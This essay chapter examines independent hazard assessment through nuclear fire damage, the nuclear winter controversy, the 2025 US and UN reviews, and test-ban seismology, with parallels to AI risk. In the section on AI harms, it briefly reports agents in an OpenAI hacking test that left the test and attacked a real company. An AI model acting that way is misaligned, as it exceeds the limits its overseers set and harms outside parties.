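Describing a hazard sometimes still reveals how to cause it. A convincing demonstration that a model can help with a cyberattack may contain most of what an attacker needs. Sharing safety measures can also reveal sensitive information. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, on American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing the more complex devices risked exposing sensitive information on each side, so it took close technical cooperation and a high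 degree of trust. In such cases an assessor can publish the conclusion and let a second cleared team repeat the test. This would give readers more assurance than a single team's findings, but less than seeing the evidence themselves.

Özcan and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes could work with security agencies on classified data and turn the results into guidance that other countries can use. This would probably protect the secrets, but it would also give influence over the assessment to security agencies, which may want to use the models themselves.

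Whoever issues the clearances would have similar influence, and officials have used that power badly. Byers's *Fermi and Szilard* describes how Army intelligence investigated both men in August 1940. The investigators advised against employing either on secret work, although the American research depended on them and Szilard had done more than anyone to keep it secret. Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954 partly because of advice he had given. Assessors whose clearance depends on the developer, or on an agency that wants the developer to succeed, have the same reason to be careful about what they advise. Some other body should therefore issue clearances, hear appeals and settle disputes over what assessors may publish. Assessors should be free to state that they left something out, what kind of information it was and who insisted on leaving it out.

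## What official assessments leave out, from fire damage to nuclear winter

Before anyone collects data for an assessment, somebody sets its scope by deciding which harms to count. A study can be right about every harm it counts and still badly understate the danger because it leaves others out. Assessors can acknowledge an omission only if they know about it. American officials studied nuclear weapons for almost forty years without calculating how smoke from burning cities might affect the climate.

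### Why war planners counted blast but not fire

A nuclear explosion knocks buildings down with its shock wave and sets them on fire with its heat. If enough fires burn at once, they merge into a mass fire, whose rising hot air draws in wind from every side. Such a fire burned the centre of Hiroshima. Lynn Eden, a researcher at Stanford University, found in *Whole World on Fire* (2004) that for decades American war planners calculated only the damage from the blast. She estimated that the true damage could be two to five times what they predicted.

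The gap grows with the size of the bomb. A given blast pressure reaches out to a distance proportional to the cube root of the yield, Y, so the area it flattens grows as Y^(2/3). Heat thins out with the square of the distance, so in clear air the area hot enough to catch fire grows roughly as Y. Therefore

fire area / blast area ∝ Y^(1/3)

A 300-kiloton warhead is about 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. It would flatten about 7 times the area but could set fire to nearly 20 times the area. Haze and hills would block some of the heat, so the area burned would be smaller than that.

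Eden's explanation is organisational. American air commanders had committed themselves to precision bombing before the Second World War. Their planners needed to know how close a bomb had to explode to destroy a particular factory, and they could learn this from research on blast. As that work succeeded, they gained more staff, tests and formulas for blast. Fire seemed too unpredictable to include because it depends on the weather and on what buildings contain. Eden calls such habits of thought organisational frames. According to the definition Hughes quotes in a review of the book, an organisation's frame determines "what counts as problems" and which solutions the organisation will consider.

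Eden found that experts outside the military made the imbalance worse. This counts against premise 2, the claim that outsiders corrected official judgements, because outsiders who adopt an official list of harms will miss the same ones. A few researchers tried to model fire, but uncertainty and resistance inside the organisations slowed them, according to Atomic Archive's review of Eden's book, *Whole World on Fire*. American war planners nearly adopted their predictions in the early 1990s but in the end did not.

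The omission made each weapon look weaker, so planners asked for more. Eden concludes that the United States built far more warheads, and more destructive ones, than its own war plans required. Bakich, another reviewer, adds that officials underestimated what they were risking in a nuclear crisis.

Physics Today's hostile review, *Whole World on Fire*, objected that specialists had long known about fire damage, and took Eden to be alleging a deliberate cover-up. Her explanation doesn't require a cover-up, because specialists can know something for years without anybody including it in the calculations used to decide how many bombs to buy. A more serious weakness is that she studied only one country. In *Response to My Critics*, Eden concedes that she did no archival research on Britain and got only unclear answers from retired Russian generals. British bombers had deliberately burned German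 cities during the war. If British nuclear planners later counted fire damage, that would support Eden's explanation, but if they also left it out, the difficulty of predicting fire probably mattered more than American doctrine did.

### How burning cities could darken the sky

Officials left fires out of their damage estimates, so they had no reason to include smoke. A 1975 National Academy of Sciences study of the worldwide effects of nuclear war considered damage to the ozone layer and dust from explosions. In a 1982 article for the journal *Ambio*, the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks added smoke from burning forests and fuel. Another group of scientists, which was then rechecking the Academy's study, extended its work to include smoke from cities.

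The suspected chain of events starts with soot, the black carbon in smoke. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, has no rain, so soot that gets there can stay for years. Sunlight warms the particles, and the air around them rises and carries them higher. In *Nuclear Winter Update*, Schiff cites satellite observations of smoke from Canadian forest fires rising this way in 2017.

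Less sunlight then reaches the ground. If soot of mass M spreads evenly over an area A, and k measures how much light each gram blocks, the share of sunlight that gets through is

T = e^(−kM/A)

A soot layer that lets through half the sunlight would let through a quarter with twice as much soot, and an eighth with three times as much. The first few million tonnes therefore block more light than later ones. With less sunlight, land cools quickly, less water evaporates from the oceans, and rainfall drops. Crops can fail even without a summer frost if the growing season is a few weeks too short.

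Most of the controversy has been about M. In simplified form,

M = n × a × f × e × s

where n is the number of fires, a the area of each, f the weight of material burned per square metre, e the share of it that becomes soot and s the share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere. Take 100 fires of 13 square kilometres each, 200 kilograms burned per square metre and 2% of that turning into soot. If all of it reaches the stratosphere, M is about 5 million tonnes. If the cities contain a tenth as much fuel and only a tenth of the soot gets that high, M is about 50,000 tonnes, a hundredth of the first figure. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how two careful teams could describe the same war and disagree about whether the climate would notice.

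### The 1983 paper and its publicity

The group that rechecked the Academy's study published its results in the journal *Science* on 23 December 1983. *Nuclear winter*, by Turco, Toon and colleagues, became known as TTAPS, from the initials of its five authors. The S stands for Carl Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell University and a famous television presenter. Three of the five worked for NASA and Richard Turco worked for a California company with defence contracts, so they were not complete outsiders.

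They adapted a model they had built to study volcanic eruptions, which represented the atmosphere as a single column of air, with layers but no winds. They ran it separately for land and ocean, with sunlight averaged over the year. In many simulated wars of several thousand megatons, average light fell to a few per cent of normal. In 1990, *Climate and Smoke*, by Turco, Toon and colleagues, gave the original results as average cooling over land of 10 to 25°C, and at most 30 to 35°C in continental interiors. Even a war of 100 megatons could have severe effects if the bombs fell on cities. The original paper called its results "necessarily imprecise".

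Before announcing their work, the authors circulated a draft in spring 1983, and in April about a hundred scientists discussed it at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. This was more scrutiny than most papers get before publication. But the public heard the conclusions almost eight weeks before readers could study the paper in *Science*. Sagan described them in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, on 30 October, and a large press conference and scientific meeting followed in Washington the next day.

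A public relations firm helped with the launch. One of the firm's publicists, Porter, recalled in Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) that the American invasion of Grenada a few days earlier had helped, because military restrictions left reporters there with little to report and they came home needing a story.

Sagan also drew political conclusions while the *Science* paper was still in press. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) argued for cutting arsenals to a small percentage of their size, below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe. This required a rough threshold for the number of weapons, which the science could hardly supply. By the formula for M, 100 bombs on dense cities might produce more soot than 1,000 on missile silos in the desert.

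### Milder results, from several directions

A model of a single column of air leaves out wind from the sea. Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson, of the civilian National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, used a three-dimensional model, in which the oceans kept the coasts warmer and rain removed some of the smoke. The season also made a large difference, because there is little sunlight for smoke to block in a northern winter. In 1986 they wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the global catastrophe originally predicted was very improbable, and suggested that "nuclear fall" described the cooling better than "nuclear winter". They still thought the effects on food could be serious for countries far from the war.

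The National Research Council, which carries out studies for the Academy, had reported a year earlier on work funded by the Department of Defense. Its committee assumed that a 6,500-megaton war would produce 180 million tonnes of smoke, but considered anything from 20 to 650 million tonnes plausible. It gave no probability of severe cooling, but found a "clear possibility" that a large part of the northern temperate zone would be severely affected.

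The international study known as SCOPE, after the scientific committee that organised it, put more weight on farming. About 300 scientists from more than 30 countries concluded in 1985 that famine could kill more people than the explosions, and could kill people in countries that no bomb had hit, because even a few degrees of cooling in the growing season can ruin a rice harvest.

In Moscow, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov had run a three-dimensional model in 1983 and found strong cooling over the continents. Their result gave the American findings less independent support than its Soviet origin suggested, because they used the American group's figures for smoke and adapted an American model of the atmosphere. Two arguments that share inputs can share a mistake, as the two calculations about igniting the air could have done.

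Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, writes that these studies softened the most extreme predictions but upheld the general finding. He also thinks scientists have been divided by employer ever since, with universities and civilian agencies on one side and the American weapons laboratories on the other. Edward Teller, who had raised the fear of igniting the air in 1942, fits that description. By the time of the nuclear winter debate, he was a champion of the weapons laboratory at Livermore. He called Sagan a "propagandizer", though he argued that the climatic effects were uncertain and did not deny that cooling could occur. Thompson and Schneider are exceptions, since they were civilian scientists who produced the best-known milder results.

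### Modern models and their critics

Research revived in 2007, when Stenchikov, by then in the United States, worked with Alan Robock, Brian Toon and others. They simulated a war in which India and Pakistan each used 50 bombs of the size dropped on Hiroshima. In the simulation, the war put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere and cooled the world by about 1.3°C on average. For a war between Russia and the United States, they assumed 150 million tonnes of soot, which cooled the world by 7 to 8°C for several years. In 2019 Joshua Coupe and colleagues put the same 150 million tonnes into a newer model and again found freezing summers across much of the Northern Hemisphere. The agreement supports the climate models but cannot confirm the amount of soot, which both teams assumed.

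Lili Xia and colleagues then used such results as inputs to models of crops and fisheries in a 2022 *Nature Food* paper. *Steadfast Noon (e la possibile risposta russa)?*, an article on the website of the Italian peace campaign PeaceLink, gives rounded versions of their figures for regional wars.

| Weapons used | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | Famine deaths within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
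| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 260 million |
| 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 930 million |
| 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |

In these scenarios, famine kills roughly ten to eighteen times as many people as the explosions, so an assessment that covered only the explosions would leave out most of the deaths. The figures assume that countries stop trading food, and they depend on soot estimates that are still disputed.

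Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos challenged it in 2018. They simulated the fire itself, for the same war of 100 small bombs, and found that only about 0.2 million tonnes of soot would reach the stratosphere, too little for significant global cooling. Robock and two colleagues replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled a suburb with little to burn, stopped the fire simulation after 40 minutes and left out the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, which drives smoke upwards. A group at Livermore reported in 2020 that the cooling depended heavily on the fuel, with lasting cooling if cities were densely packed and little if they were not. Livermore is a weapons laboratory, so its result is further evidence that scientists did not divide purely by employer.

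Ross complains that the weapons laboratories do not work with the civilian scientists, who learn about the laboratories' studies from conferences and publications. He does not dismiss the criticisms. The two sides would probably narrow their disagreement faster by jointly simulating one agreed city and publishing their assumptions side by side than by each writing more papers.

### The 2025 American review

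Congress asked for a new review, and the National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in June 2025. The committee set out four scenarios for researchers to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads respectively. According to the report, many earlier studies assumed far larger exchanges than today's arsenals allow, and some assumed that a country would fire all its weapons, when about half is more likely.

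The committee followed the chain from explosion to fire, soot, climate, crops and society, and listed the unknowns at each link. There are no good maps of how much flammable material modern cities contain, and nobody knows how rubble burns compared with standing buildings, or how much of the rising soot would be washed out by rain. Uncertainty accumulates along the chain, so it is greatest for how many people would starve, the outcome most people care about. The committee recommended that different teams run their models on identical inputs, as climate scientists have long done, to find out which disagreements come from the models and which from the assumptions.

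Ross notes that existing studies agree that the world will cool substantially if a great deal of soot reaches the upper atmosphere. They differ on whether that much soot would get there.

The review was careful, but the committee did not choose its scope, and its official task excluded radioactive fallout. The committee did no modelling and did not link any of its four war scenarios to an outcome, so the review does not show how bad any of them might be. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons laboratories, funded the review, as the National Academies acknowledge. The committee also recommended that this agency convene the experts who will write more detailed war scenarios. The experts may do this well, but an agency that chooses the scenarios strongly influences how much soot researchers will study.

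At the study's launch, committee members urged researchers to look less at extreme cases and more at the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. That is good advice for describing a likely war, but the extreme cases may matter most when deciding how much risk to accept, because a small chance of billions of deaths can outweigh a large chance of far fewer.

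### The UN panel on the effects of nuclear war

The United Nations had last studied the effects of nuclear war in 1988. Scientific advisers to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons suggested a new study, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*. Ireland and New Zealand proposed it to the General Assembly. In November 2024, 144 countries voted for it in committee, according to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations. China was the only nuclear-armed country among them. Britain, France and Russia voted against, and the United States abstained. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December.

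Britain's ambassador David Riley said that the facts were already well known and that a panel could not produce new evidence, and he also mentioned the cost (Riley, *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*). He was right that nobody needs another study to know that nuclear war would be horrible. But seven months later the American review listed dozens of scientific unknowns that determine whether a war between two countries would starve people in a hundred others.

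The Secretary-General appointed 21 members to the panel in July 2025. They serve in a personal capacity, and their fields range from atmospheric science to animal nutrition. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War* lists Stenchikov, whose models showed severe cooling, and Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos, whose laboratory disputes them. It also lists Zhao Wuwen of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. Some of these members would not count as independent under the five questions about employers, money, data, agenda and publication. As on UNSCEAR, the committee on radiation, opposing interests may partly substitute for independence, since a conclusion that both Stenchikov and Dubey sign will be hard to dismiss as partisan.

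The members first met in September 2025 and chose Ana María Cetto, a Mexican physicist, as chair. Cetto (2025), in *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*, described three working groups, which cover the physical effects of explosions, the direct harm to people, farming and ecosystems, and the knock-on effects for economies and governments. The first group covers fire, climate and radiation, so the panel's scope is wider than the American review's. The panel consulted governments and campaigners in New York in April 2026 and scheduled further sessions in Geneva for September. In November 2026 Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described the work as still under way. The final report is due in 2027.

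Some members already have a message in mind. Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told reporters after the first meeting that he hoped to show "that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race" (Jiji Press' *U.N. Nuclear War Panel Launched with Hibakusha as Deputy Chair*). Published models do not predict extinction. Even in the largest war that Xia and colleagues studied, with about 5 billion famine deaths, many people survive. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, said in April 2026 that the panel did not aim to be alarmist (Nakamitsu (2026), in *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*). But in the same speech she said she wanted it to make clear the true costs of deterrence policies. Readers who support deterrence will look for signs that the panel reached its conclusions before examining the evidence.

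### Discovery or false alarm

People mostly outside the weapons programme found a major effect that official studies had missed since 1945, and this is true whatever the eventual figure for soot. Officials took smoke seriously only after the *Ambio* and *Science* papers, and the Department of Defense then paid for research on it. The American weapons laboratories now publish their own simulations of burning cities, so they probably consider the question worth studying.

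The other reading is that Sagan and his colleagues turned a preliminary model into a campaign, and that later scientists lost credibility when the estimates fell. This reading also has some merit. In January 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt harvests in South Asia. Most of the smoke stayed low and the effects were regional, and he later admitted the error. Oil wells scattered across a desert are a poor test of burning cities, but people who had heard both predictions from Sagan could reasonably trust the one about nuclear winter less.

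The two readings are compatible. TTAPS was right to add smoke to the list of harms, but the temperatures it predicted were too low for many of the wars it described. Sagan's mistake was to use the authority of the discovery to support the first temperature estimates, and a proposal for arms cuts, before other teams had tried to reproduce those estimates.

It is harder to establish whether the predictions of nuclear winter changed policy. Mikhail Gorbachev said years later that they had been a great stimulus to him and others in the Soviet leadership. Ross thinks that Gorbachev took the prospect far more seriously than Ronald Reagan's government did. Nuclear arsenals began to shrink after 1986, which fits Gorbachev's account. But they would also have shrunk without the predictions, because the Soviet economy was failing and he wanted better relations with the West. Given these other causes,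 Gorbachev's recollection of his own motives is weak evidence that the predictions changed policy.

The American response is better documented. In a March 1985 report to Congress, the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, accepted that nuclear winter was possible and argued that the danger made deterrence and missile defence more necessary. Sagan had used the same hypothesis to argue for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. Officials can therefore accept an outside assessment that a hazard may be real and still leave policy unchanged, which is a problem for premise 3, the claim that outside corrections affect policy.

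### Choosing the list of harms for AI

The developers' tests are also limited in scope. OpenAI designed its test of July 2026 to measure how well its agents could hack, and the harm came from agents that left the test and attacked a real company. Even a perfectly accurate measure of hacking ability would have left out that harm, just as perfectly accurate blast figures left out fire. To avoid such omissions, an assessor should ask what each measured ability could lead to, and what that could lead to in turn, just as a nuclear blast can lead to fire, then smoke and, several steps later, famine.

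Even people with no stake in a technology have to start with a list of threats. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health began with conflict, climate change and pandemics and ended with 17 threats, according to *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity's survival by 2100* (2026), a news article about its report. The commission compared them by the years of healthy life each would take away. Putting childhood malnutrition and nuclear war on one scale makes it harder to neglect common harms in favor of spectacular ones. But a loss of political freedom is hard to express in years of healthy life, so a commission that used the same measure for AI would tend to undercount some of the harms people fear from it.

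No list of harms to assess is neutral, so it matters who can add to it. A developer, a government and outside critics could each propose harms, and the assessors could publish the ones they rejected, with reasons. In the 1950s, this process might have added fire damage to the planners' list, because specialists already knew about it, but it would not have added nuclear winter, which nobody had thought of. The only remedy for harms that nobody has thought of yet is to fund some researchers whose agenda no official body sets.

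### How loudly to warn

In September 2026 several members of the UN's scientific panel on AI criticised apocalyptic talk about the technology. A reporter had asked about recent public warnings, particularly from Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. As The Straits Times reported, Joelle Barral replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The journalist Maria Ressa complained that people talk about AI risk as if either everyone will die or the risk does not matter. Yoshua Bengio made the more practical objection that if one side shouts, the other side can shout too.

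Barral is an executive at Google DeepMind, so her employer benefits if people are less afraid of AI. Neither her job nor Coxon's resignation shows which of them is right. Calm wording isn't evidence of accuracy either. Ross makes this point about Dubey, who had urged the American review committee to be "even handed" about nuclear winter. Preferring moderate estimates to severe ones regardless of the data is also a bias. If the evidence for a catastrophe were good, an assessor who avoided alarming people would be misleading them.

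A sentence like Coxon's states a conclusion without the steps it depends on, which readers need in order to check it. Many researchers might accept that an AI system would be extremely dangerous if it were much more capable than its overseers, had aims of its own and could not be reliably stopped. They disagree about whether training will produce such aims, whether safeguards would fail and how soon any of this could happen. Scientists studying nuclear winter mostly agreed on how much cooling a given amount of soot would cause but disagreed on how much soot a war would produce, and their research became much easier to judge once they separated the two questions.

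Anyone who issues an early warning about AI can likewise state which steps rest on measurements, which on models and which on judgement. They should publish their method on the same day as the warning, as Sagan could have done by waiting eight weeks. If the danger is close, a longer delay may be impossible, and then publishing a wide range of estimates is better than saying nothing. In 1985 the National Research Council's committee could not say whether a war would produce 20 or 650 million tonnes of smoke. It published both figures and still told the government that severe effects were a clear possibility.

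## Scientific assessment shared between rival states

When rival states share a scientific assessment, it matters most whether each side can collect the evidence itself or check how the other side collected it. Scientists' financial independence from companies and weapons agencies does not make a rival government trust them more. In the 1950s Soviet officials had little reason to care whether an American seismologist worked for the Atomic Energy Commission or a university, because he was American either way. They wanted evidence that did not depend on his honesty. UNSCEAR, the UN radiation committee, relied partly on such evidence when rival governments pooled their fallout measurements. Test-ban seismology was harder, because each government suspected the other of wanting to hide the explosions that scientists were trying to measure.

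### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Nuclear explosions in the air leave radioactive debris that aircraft can collect, and explosions in the sea make sounds that carry across oceans. A deep underground explosion may produce only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

The first fully contained underground test, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier explosion, took place in Nevada on 19 September 1957. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) recounts that the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected it no more than 250 miles (400 kilometres) away. After scientists protested, the commission raised the distance to 3,700 kilometres, because a station in Alaska had recorded the test. But the Alaskan record for that day contained many other signals of similar size, and about ten earthquakes a day around the world produce comparable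 waves. A monitoring network therefore has to detect an event and then identify it as an earthquake or an explosion, and identification is much harder.

In 1958 experts accepted only one method of telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the fastest seismic waves, called P-waves, should first move the ground upwards at every distant station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, and the first movement is upwards at some stations and downwards at others. A clear downward first movement at any station would therefore show that the event was an earthquake. The method needed many stations and honest people to run them. Western experts pointed out that a technician could make an upward movement register as a downward one by switching a few wires.

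### The Geneva experts and the data that upset their agreement

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, at first refused technical talks because he thought a test ban was a political matter. President Eisenhower insisted on them, and Khrushchev gave in. The Soviet side saw the talks as a formality before a treaty, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Scientists came from eight countries, but Scoville described it as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an article for American intelligence officers. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90% of events equivalent to 1 kiloton or more. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested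 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and expected them to identify 90% of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. The remaining events would need on-site inspection. The Soviet experts estimated that there would be 20 of these a year, and the Americans estimated 100.

Both sides agreed to recommend a network based on Penney's proposal, but they did not agree on who could order an inspection. The West wanted every unexplained event to trigger one, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each country. The technical agreement was also weaker than it looked, since the experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion.

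In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests, the Hardtack II series. The following January, American diplomats told their Soviet counterparts that the Geneva network would identify events reliably only above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year might look like 5-kiloton explosions, whereas the experts had estimated 20 to 100.

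Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, and his colleagues then theorized that a large cavern could muffle a nuclear explosion. An explosion packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong seismic wave. They calculated that in a large enough cavern, the pressure on the walls would be too low to crush the rock. It would spring back, and the seismic signal might be up to 300 times weaker, so a 300-kiloton bomb could pass for a 1-kiloton one. An American panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner thought a tenfold reduction was more likely.

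Edward Teller, who opposed a test ban, had suggested research into how a country could cheat on one. The Soviet delegation asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on this. But Teller's motives had no bearing on whether the physics was right, and Hans Bethe, who supported a ban, checked the theory and helped present it to the Soviets in 1959. After several meetings, they accepted that it was valid on paper but objected that nobody had shown it could work.

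### Two national readings of the same data

Seismologists from both sides met again in November and December 1959 to discuss the Hardtack data. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) uses the verbatim records to show how they argued. The Soviet experts attacked the American seismograph because it differed from the design agreed in 1958. None of the scientists broke with their own side over the instrument.

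The most important disagreement was over how large a seismic signal a given bomb produces. Seismologists measure a signal by its magnitude, M, which rises by one for each tenfold increase in the size of the wave. The two delegations used data from the same explosions but derived different formulas relating M to the yield in kilotons, Y. The table compares their formulas with ones that Richards and Zavales quote from later research.

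| Source | Formula | M for 1 kiloton | M for 5 kilotons |
|---|---|---|---|
| American experts, 1959 | M = 3.65 + log Y | 3.65 | 4.35 |
| Soviet experts, 1959 | M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y | 4.20 | 4.67 |
| Nevada test site, 1981 | M = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | 3.92 | 4.49 |
| Main Soviet test site, 1992 | M = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | 4.45 | 4.97 |

Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so the gap of about half a magnitude at 1 kiloton led to very different earthquake counts. The Americans concluded that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as large as a 1-kiloton explosion, and the Soviet experts concluded 3,000.

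Part of the difference arose because the Soviet side left out stations roughly 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres from the explosions. There was a physical reason to do so, since a layer deep in the earth bends waves away from that zone and makes signals there unusually faint. Leaving the stations out also raised the average magnitude, which suited the Soviet government. The American mathematician John Tukey said that almost any other statistician would find the procedure peculiar.

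The later formula for Nevada puts the true value almost exactly halfway between the two estimates. Explosions at the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, turned out to be easier to detect than even the Soviet experts had claimed, because the rock there carries signals so well. Neither delegation could have known this, because the Soviet Union had not yet carried out an underground nuclear test.

Barth found no evidence that the scientists on either side disbelieved their own arguments. The American delegation included both supporters and opponents of a ban, yet every expert sided with his own country on the technical questions. Each side probably resolved doubtful points to avoid the mistake it feared more. The Americans feared missing a secret test, and the Soviet government feared admitting inspectors who might be spies. Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, also treated the 1958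 report as a binding contract, so he saw any new data as an attempt to back out. The experts would have had less to fight about if they had agreed in 1958 on how to revise their findings.

Politicians could also use the uncertainty. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records American officials discussing the Hardtack data and how a breakdown in the talks would look. One argued that failure over monitoring would be better for public relations than failure over the link to wider disarmament.

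### What governments still had to decide

From 1960 the negotiators bargained over how many inspections a year the Soviet Union would allow. The United States first asked for about 20, and the Soviet Union offered 3. By early 1963 the United States wanted 8 to 10, and the Soviet Union offered 2 or 3.

The American figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect 30% of unidentified events. Suppose that inspectors check a share q of such events, chosen at random, and that an inspection always exposes a nuclear test. A country that carries out n secret tests is caught at least once with probability

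P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each test has a 30% chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one is 66% for three tests and 83% for five. Seismologists could estimate how many events would look suspicious, but they couldn't determine by measurement how high a chance of being caught would be enough. That was a question of risk management, and Richards and Zavales think governments often handed such questions to technical experts.

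Monitoring improved quickly during these years. On the Berkner panel's advice, the United States paid for seismological research and set up about 125 standard stations around the world. In 1962, better records lowered the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. In 1963, James Brune and colleagues found that most earthquakes produce surface waves, which spread along the ground, 5 to 10 times as large as those from comparable explosions. Comparing two kinds of wave proved a much more reliable way to distinguish explosions from earthquakes than looking for the first movement.

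Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s, seismologists could do what the United States had asked of them in 1963. They could mistake about zero earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China for a 5-kiloton explosion, although Romney had told Congress the number was 100 to 500. Muffling a bomb was also harder in practice than in theory. In 1962 American engineers planned a $3.2 million cavern for a test explosion of just 100 tons. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting construction.

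Richards and Zavales had the benefit of more than 1,500 later underground tests, and caution was reasonable in 1959. But Romney overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated both the sensitivity of the network and the strength of the signals, and all three errors made monitoring look harder. The Soviet proposals also had faults, such as ruling out inspection of any event deeper than 60 kilometres. That rule could have prevented inspection of a real nuclear test. When the United States exploded a 3-kiloton bomb about 350 metres underground in New Mexico in 1961, analysts calculated its depth as 130 kilometres.

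These errors provided an excuse for not banning underground tests in 1963, but they were probably not the main obstacle. The weapons laboratories wanted to go on testing, and the American military made a vigorous underground programme a condition of supporting the 1963 treaty. Governments did not finish a comprehensive treaty until 1996, almost thirty years after seismologists had met the American requirement.

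### The Group of Scientific Experts

The next attempt began on 22 July 1976, when, according to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), negotiators in Geneva set up a group of scientific experts to study how countries could cooperate in detecting seismic events. Sweden, which had no nuclear weapons, had proposed the group. Governments appointed its members, according to NORSAR, the Norwegian seismic research centre, so they were not independent of the states concerned. They had to specify a monitoring network and a way of exchanging data, but they did not have to say whether the network would be good enough for a treaty, the question on which the experts had split in 1959.

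This narrower task let them keep working when relations between the governments were bad. In 1984, during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, they sent the Conference on Disarmament a report they had adopted unanimously. They also ran worldwide trials in which countries exchanged real data, so the network was partly running before the treaty text was complete. The 1996 treaty provides for 170 seismic stations, the same number as in the design that came out of Penney's proposal.

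The treaty is still not in force because nine countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, by the physicists von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), reports that all nuclear-armed states except North Korea have nevertheless complied since 1998. It adds that the Trump administrations accused Russia and China of small secret tests but gave no evidence against Russia and only ambiguous seismic evidence against China.

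### Seismometers beside the test sites

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, but Ronald Reagan's government declined. On 28 May 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three seismic stations around each country's main test site. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the NRDC, had proposed the stations at a workshop in Moscow. Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the academy, obtained his government's approval over a weekend.

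American seismologists reached Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first year's cost at $2.4 million and said permanent instruments in deep boreholes would detect explosions of a few tons on the test site. The teams later set off chemical explosions to measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves. These measurements helped seismologists estimate the yields of Soviet tests.

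The project showed that the Soviet government would let foreigners run instruments near its main test site, after decades of calling inspection a cover for spying. It left open whether the Americans could stay if testing resumed. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Moscow had not decided whether they could record Soviet nuclear explosions. The American government was also reluctant, and would not let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites in Nevada unless they also watched an American test and a demonstration of the administration's preferred measuring device.

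On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest tests for a year. The NRDC reported that the stations had helped to persuade moderate members, but negotiators from the House and Senate dropped the measure that autumn. Congress passed a moratorium only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Von Hippel and colleagues, who took part in these events and so are well informed but not neutral, credit the project with a "dramatic impact" in the House. The six-year delay suggests that other causes mattered more to the eventual moratorium.

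Other visits showed that both governments had been wrong. In 1987 Velikhov took an American delegation to a large radar in Siberia that Washington said broke the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The visitors concluded that it was an early-warning radar and could not direct a defensive battle, as some Americans had feared it could. However, the treaty allowed early-warning radars only on a country's borders, and two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation.

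The seismic project was private only on the American side. The Communist Party's leadership approved it on 9 July, the day the equipment arrived, in the CPSU Central Committee's resolution *On building seismic stations* (1986). The leadership named Velikhov to head the Soviet side, told the propaganda department to publicise the project, and ordered an interview with him in the newspaper *Pravda*. The Soviet scientists were therefore not independent, and the party hoped to gain from their work. But a seismometer that Americans had built and installed would still have recorded a secret explosion.

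### Pugwash and its Soviet delegates

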